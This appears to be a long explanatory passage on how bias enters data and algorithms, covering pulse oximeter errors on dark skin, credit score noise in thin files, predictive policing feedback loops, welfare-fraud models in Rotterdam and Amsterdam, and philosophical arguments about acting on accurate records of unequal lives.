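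The devices did better on darker skin in two respects. All five read too low at high saturations, so the upward shift on dark skin brought those readings closer to the truth, and patients with darker skin had fewer false alarms. Poor circulation in critically ill patients may have increased the errors, and the results for cheap home devices may not apply to the oximeters hospitals use.

### When software learns from the readings

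A model whose only input is a patient's oximeter reading predicts the same risk of hidden low oxygen for everyone with that reading. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, estimate that at a reading of 94%, this risk is 14% for Black patients and 7% for white patients. If a fifth of the patients with that reading in the training set are Black and the rest are white, the model will learn the average risk, 0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 7% = 8.4%. This is slightly too high for white patients and much too low for Black patients.

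In *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of models to isolate this effect. The models in each pair were identical except that one received the oximeter reading and the other received the value from the blood sample. Any systematic difference between their predictions must therefore come from the device.

Oximeter error can also help a model predict a patient's race. In *Bias in vital signs?* (2025), researchers trained models to predict ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance. Models given oximeter readings reached 0.72, compared with 0.60 for models given values from an arterial line. An oximeter reading can therefore act as a proxy for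 race even in a dataset that doesn't record it.

The error can also affect training labels. Sleep clinics often grade sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens, by counting the disturbances that lower the oxygen reading by at least 4%. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study of two large groups of patients, in which the share of breathing disturbances that met this criterion was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one group and 20% lower in the other. A score based on heart rate showed no comparable gap. Software trained to predict the oxygen-based grade would learn to understate the illness in Black patients.

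An error that grows as oxygen falls could explain this result. If a patient's saturation drops from 96% to 91% but the device shows 96% to 92.5%, the clinic doesn't count the disturbance. A constant error could not explain the result, because it would cancel out when the clinic subtracts one reading from another. Oxygen levels may also respond differently to the same disturbance in the two groups, which a comparison with blood samples could test.

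No one knows how many people the error has harmed. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (2024), a systematic review, concludes that hidden low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients and that patients who have it fare worse. But the review found too little evidence to conclude firmly whether the resulting harm differs by race.

### The American regulator's position

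The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect pulse oximeter readings. It held expert meetings in 2022 and 2024 and issued draft guidance for manufacturers on 7 January 2025, according to its *Pulse Oximeters* page. MedTech Dive reported that the draft calls for testing each device on at least 150 people, up from at least 10 in the 2013 guidance. FDA also wants manufacturers to assess skin tone with both a colour chart and an objective measurement.

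The blog post *We have been auditing the wrong layer* describes a study of 34 oximeters in which 18 could pass or fail depending on which volunteers the analysts included. Larger tests should make the results depend less on chance, but they won't necessarily be harder to pass. The post also reports that more devices passed when the test group grew beyond 24 people.

Martin and colleagues think the draft is too lenient. It would accept a 1.5-point difference between light and dark skin at the saturations they studied, about the largest they found. A device could therefore meet the proposed standard and still miss far more cases of low oxygen in patients with dark skin.

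The guidance is also not binding, and manufacturers have often ignored the 2013 version. According to an analysis reported by Sleep Review, only 25% of FDA clearance summaries since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour. Some companies are working on the problem. Medtronic, for example, has announced FDA clearance for an oximeter designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the FDA had made the final version of the draft guidance a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which means the agency will publish it only if it has the resources.

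### Credit scores built on thin files

A credit score can be accurate on average for a group and still predict default poorly for individuals in it. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied how well VantageScore 3.0, a common American score, predicts default among mortgage applicants. They used credit reports for 50 million people from 2009 to 2017, linked to property records and marketing data.

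Lenders don't find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid a mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether these applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the next two years. This is a reasonable substitute, since the same measure tracked mortgage default closely among people who got mortgages. The researchers had to infer race from names and addresses, which will have put some people in the wrong group and probably made the measured gap between groups smaller than the real one.

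The score's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random person who repays above a random person who defaults. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for applicants in the lowest quarter of incomes than for those with higher incomes.

Either the scoring model or the data could be at fault. A model trained mostly on white borrowers might apply patterns that don't hold for other groups. In that case, training a separate model for each group should help, and so should giving minority borrowers more weight in training. Blattner and Nelson tried both on 364,979 applicants with 219 pieces of information from each credit file, using a simple statistical model and two machine-learning methods that were more flexible. The gaps hardly changed, and the same facts in a file seemed to predict default in much the same way for every group.

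The groups' files differed a great deal, however, in how much they contained and how informative they were.

| Feature of the file | Less informative files | More informative files | Minority applicants with the less informative kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | 1–2 accounts: AUC 0.72 | 10–14 accounts: AUC 0.85 | About twice the share among other applicants |
| Past defaults | 90 or more days late: AUC 0.72 | No default: AUC 0.82 | About twice the share among other applicants |

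Blattner and Nelson then sorted applicants into nine categories by the thickness of their files, their past defaults and whether they had held a mortgage. For minority applicants, the total gap in AUC was 0.054. Even if the score had worked equally well for both groups within each category, the difference in how the groups were spread across the categories would have produced a gap of 0.025, or 46% of the total. The highest such share they found was 53%. This part of the gap includes the effects of past defaults and of having few types of loan as well as thin files, though people sometimes attribute it to thin files alone.

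The other half of the gap came mainly from people with no record of default. One possible reason is that minority and low-income borrowers more often use lenders that don't report to the main credit bureaus, such as payday lenders. But when Blattner and Nelson added payday loan records, the gap did not shrink. Another possible reason is that these borrowers have less stable incomes, which makes a first default harder to predict. In that case, even complete records would predict their defaults less well, and this part of the gap would reflect a real inequality rather than a fault in the records.

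### The cost of a noisy score

Blattner and Nelson built a model of a lender to find out how much the noise matters for lending. The lender combines the credit score with everything else it knows about an applicant. They estimated that the random error in the score has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. As in Phelps's model of test scores, a lender with strict approval standards will turn away many creditworthy applicants because it can't trust their scores.

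According to the model, the gaps in approval rates would shrink by up to half if the scores were equally precise for everyone. For minority applicants, nearly half of the additional approvals would come from lenders no longer rejecting people who were worth lending to, which would benefit lenders as well as borrowers. The model assumes that lenders know how noisy each applicant's score is. This is plausible for thin credit files, which lenders can see, but less so for hidden differences in income stability. The model also leaves out interest rates, so it does not capture the cost to people who get a loan on worse terms.

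Nobody can identify which refused applicants would have repaid their loans. A refusal can also lead to further refusals, because it leaves the applicant with less credit history, which makes the next score less reliable.

### Would unprejudiced staff have produced the same errors?

The oximeter's error depends on how skin absorbs light, so it would be the same whether or not the nurse using it was prejudiced. Designers might have noticed the error sooner if they had tested their devices on more people with dark skin. But failing to test for a problem is not the same as holding a stereotype, and the clearance records don't show why so many manufacturers left skin colour out.

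Even credit bureaus and lenders with no prejudiced staff would produce less accurate scores for minority borrowers today, because they would work from the same thin files. Past prejudice may have helped make those files thin. If loan officers once refused good applicants because of their race, those applicants lost the chance to build a credit history, and replacing the officers now would not supply the missing history.

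The health-cost algorithm is the hardest of the three to judge. Unprejudiced programmers could easily have chosen the same label, and unprejudiced billing clerks would have recorded the same costs. But doctors help determine how much care a patient receives, and so how much that care costs. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research showing that doctors perceive Black patients differently, including in how much pain they can tolerate. They also cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when the researchers assigned them a Black doctor. Other causes, such as poor transport or a job that leaves no time for appointments, don't involve doctors' attitudes. The study doesn't divide the $1,801 difference in spending among these causes, so it can't show how much smaller the error would have been if the doctors had been unprejudiced.

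## Cases that fit both definitions or neither

The health-cost algorithm was hard to classify because doctors' attitudes may have influenced the spending it used as a measure of need. Prejudice bias depends on whether prejudice shaped the data, while measurement bias depends on whether the record is wrong in a way that differs between groups, so a case can fit both definitions or neither.

| | The record is wrong, and more so for one group | The record is accurate |
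|---|---|---|
| Prejudice shaped the data | Arrests as a measure of drug offences, where officers search some neighbourhoods harder because of a stereotype | Genuine photographs of programmers, chosen by someone who pictures programmers as men |
| Prejudice did not shape the data | Oximeter readings on dark skin | Repayment records showing that single parents, who have less money, miss more payments |

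The photographs count as accurate because each one shows a real programmer. The collection would also be a poor measure of how many programmers are women.

Measurement bias depends on what the data are used for, whereas prejudice bias does not. Arrest records may be a very inaccurate measure of who uses drugs. But a police force can use the same records without error to work out how many cells it needs, because every recorded arrest took place. If prejudice influenced the arrests, the records reflect it in both uses.

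### Arrests as a measure of drug crime

Buyers and sellers of drugs seldom call the police, so officers find most drug offences by looking for them. Like the factory supervisors who watched one team more closely, they will record more offences where a stereotype leads them to look harder. Mitchell and colleagues use arrests as their example of an overlap between societal and statistical bias, because racist policing can make the measurement error differ by race.

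In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records from Oakland, California, with an independent estimate of drug use, which they made by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

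Lum and Isaac then fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sells software for forecasting where crimes will happen. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. If police had sent extra patrols to the places it selected in 2011, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents. The estimated rate of drug use was roughly the same for both groups.

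Lum answered several objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. One was that PredPol does not forecast drug crime, but the researchers chose drugs because health surveys provide a benchmark that doesn't come from the police. Another was that the benchmark places drug users where they live, which is not always where they use drugs. Lum replied that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession and that most drug use happens indoors. Some offences happen far from home, but they would have to be extraordinarily concentrated to explain a 200-fold gap. The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study used no predictions that PredPol had actually made, so it shows what the method does with such data, not what any police force did.

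The Oakland study gives strong evidence of a mismatch but does not establish its cause. Lum and Isaac note that residents' willingness to report crime also affects police records, and that nobody knows how much of the bias comes from residents and how much from officers. Oakland's records belong in the top left cell of the table only to the extent that stereotypes influenced where officers went, which is plausible but was not tested in the study.

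### How patrols produce their own evidence

Forecasting software can make the mismatch worse, because the crimes that officers discover become data for later forecasts. Lum and Isaac simulated this by adding 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent a patrol. The algorithm estimated an increasingly high probability that most crime was in the places it had already targeted.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop with a simple model. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains balls of two colours, one for each area, which represent the crimes on record. Each morning someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, a new ball of that colour goes into the urn. Whenever the urn gains a ball, the chance that it is one of A's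 is

$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A+n_B\lambda_B}$$

where *n* is the number of balls an area has and *λ* is the chance that a visit there uncovers a crime.

If the areas have equal crime rates, *λ* cancels out, and A's chance of gaining the next ball is its present share of the balls. The shares therefore have no tendency to move towards 50:50, and the officer can patrol for decades without discovering that the crime rates are equal. If prejudiced policing in the past has left A with 60 of the 100 balls, A's share may drift up or down in any one run, but its average over many runs is still 60%.

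A small real difference in crime has a larger effect. Suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. When the areas have equal numbers of balls, A gets 10/21 of the new ones, or 47.6%. Once A's share has fallen to 40%, it gets only 37.7% of the new balls. A's share of the new balls is always below its share of the old ones, so its overall share shrinks towards zero. Eventually the officer goes to B almost every day, although B has only 52% of the crime.

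Prejudice can introduce the first distortion in this loop, but the software can also create measurement bias from accurate data. HRDAG points out that even data that represented crime correctly would become unrepresentative once patrols followed the forecasts.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because those reports arrive whether or not an officer is present, but they don't remove it. Suppose A's crime rate is 10% and B's is 20%, and the system gives equal weight to reported and discovered crimes. A should get a third of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues' formula gives it about 27%. Reports can also be biased. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which a model trained on victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in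 districts where victims reported less.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that officers discover. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the system throws away 90% of the discoveries there and 10% of those in B. In their simulations, the patrols then settled close to the true crime rates. But the method assumes that officers uncover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If officers stop people in A on weaker suspicion than in B, discarding records at random doesn't remove that distortion.

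"Hot spots" policing, an older alternative to forecasting software that sends officers to places with many recent crimes, has a similar problem. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found that both this approach and PredPol's method produced feedback loops. PredPol's method had the smallest gap in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods in five of eight settings, and in some settings the extra officers went to White neighbourhoods. They warn that a longer simulation might rank the methods differently. They also treated recorded crimes as the true crimes, so their simulation could not reveal prejudice already in the city's records.

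### Arrests for violent crime

Many researchers consider arrests for violence a fairer measure of offending than drug arrests, because victims report many violent crimes and officers have less choice about whether to act. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using about 3.5 million violent offences known to police in 16 American states from 2007 to 2016. Every offence had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. The table shows the share of offences that led to an arrest.

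| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

These gaps are the opposite of what we would see if police simply arrested Black offenders more readily. Much of the difference comes from geography. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Each place arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but when the two are combined, the arrest rate is 15 percentage points lower for Black offenders because far more of them were in Memphis.

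Fogliato and colleagues discuss two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Police may also put less effort into crimes with Black victims. Most violent crime involves a victim and an offender of the same race, so neglect of Black victims would let more Black offenders escape arrest. Prejudice against a group could therefore make its members' offending look lower than it is in arrest records, even while drug enforcement makes it look higher.

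In a statistical model that accounted for weapons, injuries, location and other details, the estimated link between an offender's race and arrest changed in strength, and sometimes in direction, depending on which crimes the researchers gave more weight. They concluded that no single number describes the effect of race on arrest.

The data cover only crimes known to police, and Americans reported about two in five violent victimisations to them in 2019. Police forces may also record crimes differently, and some arrests will have been wrongful. Even so, the study gives good reason to doubt that arrests measure violent offending equally well everywhere.

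Some courts use software to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, and that software usually learns from later arrests. Suppose one person in Nashville and one in Memphis each have a 30% chance of committing one more simple assault, and police hear of every assault. At the local arrest rates of 54% and 26%, the chance of a new arrest is about 16% in Nashville (0.30 × 0.54) and 8% in Memphis (0.30 × 0.26). A model trained on arrests will tend to rate the person in Memphis as less likely to reoffend. This is clearly measurement bias, but it is much less clear whether prejudice caused it or whom it harms.

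### Welfare-fraud models in the Netherlands

Investigations of welfare fraud produce labels in much the same way as police patrols do. Someone decides whom to investigate, and an official then judges what the investigation found. The labels are also selective, because nobody knows what investigating everyone else would have uncovered.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model trained on such labels to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how the investigative newsroom obtained the model and, because of a mistake by the city, its training data. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city investigated the people with the highest scores, 1,000 on average. Some lost their benefits over small errors.

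The journalists tested gender by scoring everyone in the data twice, once as a man and once as a woman, with all else unchanged. Being a woman raised the score, and so did being young, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch. The journalists couldn't compare these scores with actual fraud rates, because the city did not release accuracy figures for each group. In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection.

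The "fraud" label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. If people who speak little Dutch make more mistakes on forms, the label will overstate how often they cheat, even if every investigator is impartial. In that case, the label would have only measurement bias. If investigators checked immigrants more closely because they suspected them, it would have prejudice bias too. Caseworkers' comments on appearance could easily bring in stereotypes, but as inputs to the model rather than labels.

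Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025) describes the city's attempt to build a fair model, called Smart Check. The model used 15 inputs to predict whether a new welfare application was "investigation worthy", and none of them stated the applicant's gender or ethnic background. Its labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that they depended on subjective judgement. The figures below are for the original model.

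| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests that it was unfair to Dutch ones. Every row except the first uses the labels to define "wrongly". The figures imply that the labels marked about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants as worth investigating. That gap could reflect caseworkers' suspicion, confusing rules or a real difference in how many applications contained errors, and the table would look the same in each case.

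The city decided to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. In a trial on recent applications that had no consequences for the applicants, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. When the city checked its existing process, non-Dutch applicants appeared slightly less likely to be wrongly investigated than Dutch ones. The model was evidently not just copying the city's current practice, although prejudiced caseworkers would be the obvious explanation for the disparity.

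To remove the gap, Amsterdam changed how much each training example counted. Among applicants labelled as worth investigating, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among the rest. This nearly eliminated the difference in the trial data. According to an entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

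In the summer of 2023, Amsterdam used the reweighted model on real applicants, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, but these didn't find problems at a noticeably higher rate, and the city shelved it that November.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the excess of investigations probably arose because the model's threshold was too low. More than half of the training examples were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Nobody has explained why the bias changed direction. The city had chosen its weights to balance the errors in one set of applications without knowing why the labels differed between groups, so it had little reason to expect the same weights to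 work on the next set.

### Accurate records of unequal lives

A payroll that understates the quality of women's work can still show correctly how much they can afford to repay each month. If a bank uses the payroll to estimate what women can repay, the data is a case of recorded inequality, even if the women's pay was low because employers were prejudiced.

The bank can defend its decisions with a short argument:

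1. The data are accurate.
2. Accurate predictions made from accurate data misjudge no group.
3. Decisions based on predictions that misjudge no group are fair.

It follows that the bank's decisions are fair. Anyone who disagrees has to reject at least one of the premises.

The first premise is often an assumption, because nobody can observe the construct directly. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) described two worldviews that people bring to such data, and *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) restates and extends them. According to "what you see is what you get", the recorded differences between groups are about as large as the real ones. According to "we're all equal", the groups are alike, so any difference in the record must be a measurement error.

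The choice of worldview matters because it leads to different decisions. In the earlier bank file, 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B are labeled good borrowers. If the bank trusts the file, it lends to exactly those people. Equal selection rates of 50% would then mean refusing 10 good borrowers in A and lending to 10 people in B who will default. If the groups are in fact equal, the file mislabels some good borrowers in B, and equal selection rates are a reasonable correction.

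Hertweck and colleagues use a lending example from Reuben Binns in which women's records show worse repayment than men's. Lenders may have been more lenient with men and allowed them to pay late, so equally reliable men and women end up with different records. Or more women may be single parents who find it harder to repay. Only in the second case do the records reflect a real difference in ability to repay, though the bank's file might look identical in both.

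Evidence can sometimes replace assumptions about whether a difference between groups in the data is real. For example, blood samples show that pulse oximeters misread oxygen levels in people with dark skin. A dataset can also exaggerate a difference that is partly real.

The second premise depends on what "misjudge" means. Suppose 30% of the women who apply for a loan are single parents, 70% of whom would repay, while 90% of all other applicants would. If the file records gender but not parenthood, the most accurate score for every woman is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 90% = 84%. A bank with a threshold of 85% refuses them all, including the majority who are as reliable as the men. The score is accurate for women on average, but it misjudges most of them by rating them too low. Better information about each applicant would correct this, but the bank would still refuse the single parents.

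### Unequal chances to develop talent

The third premise is the most disputed, because accurate predictions can reflect an injustice that happened before anyone collected data. Hertweck and colleagues add an earlier stage to Friedler and colleagues' scheme. People are born with potential, and schools, family income and other circumstances help or hinder them in developing it into abilities. Employers and banks then measure those abilities. The researchers call the effect of unequal circumstances "life's bias", and it may leave two groups with equal potential but different abilities by the time they apply for a job.

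The claim that "we're all equal" can mean that groups have equal abilities today, in which case a recorded gap is a measurement error. It can also mean that groups had equal potential at birth, which is compatible with accurate records of a gap today.

The argument for correcting life's bias is based on responsibility. An applicant isn't responsible for a faulty test and shouldn't lose a job because of it. People also aren't responsible for having grown up near a bad school. If lack of responsibility is what makes it unfair to penalise someone for a measurement error, penalising them for the bad school seems equally unfair.

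Not every unequal influence is unjust, however. Some philosophers think parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nothing unjust, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and gives those children an advantage. Others think any disadvantage people didn't choose is unjust if institutions could have prevented it. Hertweck and colleagues therefore consider a narrower rule, which requires equal selection rates for groups with equal potential when the records are biased or an unjust influence has caused the gap, but not otherwise.

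They reject even this rule, and their first counterexample is medical. Discrimination has forced many mothers from one group, the "greens", to live near polluting factories, so more of their unborn children develop a severe disorder. A perfect test finds every case, and a treatment cures the disorder but causes migraines. More green families get the treatment, as they should. Equalizing treatment rates would mean withholding the treatment from children who need it or giving it to children who don't, which would help nobody, even though the gap arose from injustice.

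Hertweck and colleagues' second counterexample concerns rescue drones after a flood. One group lives mostly in a crowded city, where each drone saves more lives, and the other mostly in thinly populated suburbs. A system that maximises the number of people saved might give city residents ten times the chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues argue that fairness calls for more equal chances, even if the groups live apart by choice and no injustice is involved. They admit this example is less decisive, since the more equal policy would save fewer people.

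The medical example succeeds because the prediction brings help to the people the injustice harmed, whereas a loan refusal denies them help. This suggests that whether it is fair to act on recorded inequality depends partly on how the decision affects people, as well as on where the inequality came from.

### Compounding injustice

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that people have a reason not to compound an earlier injustice, even if they had no part in it. In the pollution example, a hospital and an insurer may both use the same accurate prediction that green children are more likely to be ill. The hospital reduces the harm that discrimination did if it treats more green children, while the insurer adds to that harm if it charges their families more.

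Hellman's principle directly challenges the third premise, because it can count against a decision even when the data and predictions contain no error. It also explains why a bank cannot defend itself simply by saying that it didn't set women's wages. If the bank refuses a woman a loan because unjustly low pay has left her unable to afford it, she loses the loan as well as the income.

But a reason against a decision may not be strong enough to rule it out. A bank also has reasons to avoid losses, which it might pass on to other customers, some of them poor. Lending to someone who can't repay may leave that person worse off than a refusal would. Hertweck and colleagues similarly argue that a university can harm a student by admitting them to a course that is too demanding. The principle also requires a judgement about which inequalities are unjust, so people who disagree about whether bedtime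 stories create unjust inequalities will disagree about when it applies.

These objections limit the principle, but the bank's argument still fails. Its third premise is that accurate predictions are enough to make a decision fair. If compounding an injustice counts against a decision at all, accuracy isn't enough, because the bank also has to weigh the compounding against the reasons for refusing.

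### Correcting the decision rather than the data

This doesn't mean that anyone should alter the data. In *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021), Kuppler, Kern and colleagues argue that prediction and decision are separate tasks. In their view, the prediction should describe the world as accurately as possible, including its injustices, and the rule for turning predictions into decisions should then correct those injustices.

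One example is an agency that offers training to jobseekers who are likely to stay unemployed. Suppose the agency has 100 places and, because employers discriminate, 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men will still be out of work in six months. With accurate predictions, the agency can give 60 places to women and 40 to men. If it forces the predictions to be equal for both groups, each group gets 50 places. Hiding the inequality this way would add to the harm women already face from discrimination, because ten women who need training would lose their places to ten men who would have found work anyway.

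This is a strong argument against treating recorded inequality as an error. It does not apply to faulty arrest records or fraud labels, because a decision rule can correct an injustice only if it shows up in the predictions. Kuppler and colleagues accept that measurement errors need correcting at the prediction stage.

Their proposal also depends on who makes the decision. An employment agency exists to help people, so it responds to an accurate prediction of hardship by offering more help, whereas a bank that seeks only profit will use an equally accurate prediction to refuse a loan. Kuppler and colleagues acknowledge that they are relying on a hopefully benevolent decision-maker. If the decision-maker is unlikely to be benevolent, someone else has to change the rule, for example through a law or a public subsidy.

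The decision-maker may also have options other than yes and no. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a lender could offer longer loans at lower interest, and that a court could help defendants with transport, childcare or text reminders of hearings. Such measures can change the outcome the model predicts. For example, a single parent who would default on a three-year loan might manage the smaller payments on a six-year one.

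Societies sometimes choose to exclude accurate data. In the United States, bankruptcies disappear from credit reports after seven or ten years, depending on the type. Mitchell and colleagues describe a pretrial tool that stops counting missed court dates after a set period. The excluded facts might still have improved the predictions, but lawmakers and the tool's designers decided that people should not be penalized for them forever.

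## How to tell which bias a dataset has

Whether a bank should correct its data or change its decisions depends on whether the gap between groups in its records is real. The bank usually can't tell this from the records alone, because very different histories can produce the same records.

### Three histories behind one file

Suppose a bank has records on 1,000 people in each of two groups. The bank labels 800 people in group A and 600 in group B as good borrowers. At least three different histories could have produced these numbers.

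| History | What happened to group B | True number of good borrowers in B | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | A prejudiced officer marked down a quarter of its 800 good borrowers | 800 | Prejudice bias, and also measurement bias |
| Bureau | A credit bureau missed the repayments of that same quarter | 800 | Measurement bias |
| Poverty | Past exclusion left the group poorer, so only 600 could repay | 600 | Recorded inequality |

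In the first two histories, the same 200 people have the same wrong label, so the two sets of labels are identical. The third set can be identical too, if those 200 people are the ones who couldn't repay.

Let *q* be the share of group B who are truly good borrowers, and *m* the share of those good borrowers whom the file wrongly marks as bad. If the file makes no mistakes in the other direction, then

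$$\text{recorded share}=q(1-m)$$

The recorded share, *q* × (1 − *m*), is 0.6, which could be 0.8 × (1 − 0.25) or 0.6 × (1 − 0). It could also be 0.7 × (1 − 1/7), in which case half the gap is real. More records of the same kind would not show which values of *q* and *m* are correct.

Either wrong guess does harm. A bank that mistakes an error for a real difference refuses 200 people who would repay. If it makes the opposite mistake and lends to 800 people in each group, 200 of its loans to group B default.

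Other columns in the file can make one history more plausible. If the gap disappears when the bank compares people with equal savings, that fits the poverty history, but it also fits a bureau that misses repayments mainly among people with few savings, because they borrow from lenders that don't report to it. If the gap remains, the officer becomes a more likely explanation, but people in group B may also differ in something the file leaves out, such as whether relatives can help with a payment. Statistical bias detectors, which look for suspicious patterns in labels, also need some assumption about the truth.

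### The "Bias on Demand" model

Researchers can study this problem with artificial data, because they know the truth behind every record. Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*, built a model that generates such data with separate terms for historical bias and measurement bias. In slightly simplified notation, its lending example is

$$S=\alpha_R R-\alpha_Q Q-\beta_h A+\text{noise}$$

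$$P=S-\beta_m A+\text{noise}$$

*S* is a person's true tendency to repay on time, and *P* is that tendency as the bank records it. *R* stands for resources such as salary, *Q* for another characteristic such as neighbourhood, and the two *α*'s are their weights. *A* is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. People are good borrowers if *S* is above a cutoff, and the bank records them as good borrowers if *P* is above it. The historical term, *β<sub>h</sub>*, lowers the group's actual repayment, while the measurement term, *β<sub>m</sub>*, lowers only the recorded figure.

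Substituting the first equation into the second shows why the two biases look alike:

$$P=\alpha_R R-\alpha_Q Q-(\beta_h+\beta_m)A+\text{noise}$$

The bank's records depend only on the sum of the historical and measurement terms, so a historical term of 3 with no measurement term gives the same pattern as a measurement term of 3 with no historical term, apart from the amount of noise. The model has a similar pair of terms for resources, one of which lowers the group's actual salaries and the other only the recorded ones.

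Baumann and colleagues trained a model on each kind of data and tried several corrections. The effect of one correction, removing group membership from the inputs, depended on where the bias was and whether the difference between groups was real.

| Where the gap is | The difference is real | The record is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In a feature, such as a test score | No effect, because the scores still carry the gap | New unfairness, because the model can no longer allow for the faulty scores |
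| In the label, such as repayment | Equal selection rates, although repayment really differs | Decisions free of the error |

Baumann and colleagues also tested a correction that equalised the groups' true positive rates. They found that it worked when the differences between the groups were real but failed when the labels were wrong, because the rates were calculated from those labels.

The success in the bottom right cell depends on favourable assumptions. The measurement error lowered the measured value for everyone in the disadvantaged group by the same amount, and the features contained no bias. If the features had revealed group membership, the model could have learned the error from them.

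"Bias on Demand" distinguishes the poverty history from the officer and the bureau, but it doesn't distinguish those two from each other. Baumann and colleagues classify Binns's example of lenders who are more lenient with men as measurement bias, but it would also be prejudice bias if a stereotype caused the leniency.

A bank also cannot use a simulation to find out which bias term is large in its own data. It can use one to see what a correction would do under each assumption. *An Open-Source Toolkit to Generate Biased Datasets* (Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) describes the generator, which was released as free software. To find out which assumption is true, the bank needs evidence from outside the dataset.

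### Following up the recorded failures

The file lists 400 people in group B as bad borrowers. Under the officer and bureau histories, 200 of them are good borrowers, so a random sample of 100 should contain about 50 good borrowers. About 95% of such samples would contain between 42 and 58. Under the poverty history, the sample should contain none.

Real data may well reflect both histories, and the follow-up can be used to estimate how much each contributes to the gap. If 25 of the 100 followed up turn out to be good borrowers, then about 100 of the 400 are, so group B has about 700 good borrowers and about half the recorded gap is real.

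The bank needs to follow up group A as well. If half of A's 200 recorded failures are also good borrowers, A has 900 good borrowers and B has 800. The record is then wrong about both groups, and the true gap is 100 people rather than 200. Checking a sample of the recorded successes would show whether some of them are actually failures.

The check has to use new evidence, because asking the same bureau again would produce the same answer. If the bank refused these people a loan, there is no repayment to look up, and the most direct test is to lend to a random sample of them and see who repays. That is expensive, because under the poverty history all 100 loans would end in default. The refusal may also have damaged someone's finances, so a default now doesn't prove that the person would have defaulted then.

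People who are hard to trace can distort the result. Suppose the sample contains 50 good borrowers and 50 bad ones. The bank finds 40 of the good ones but only 20 of the bad ones, because the bad ones have moved more often. Good borrowers then make up 67% of the people it finds, instead of 50%, so the bank overestimates the file's errors.

### Giving the officer the same file twice

A follow-up can't show whether the officer or the bureau caused the bias, because 200 good borrowers would be among the failures either way. To find out, the bank can have the officer score 100 files that show good borrowers twice each, once marked as group A and once as group B. Waiting several weeks between the two scorings, or giving the second to another officer with the same habits, would make the files harder to recognise.

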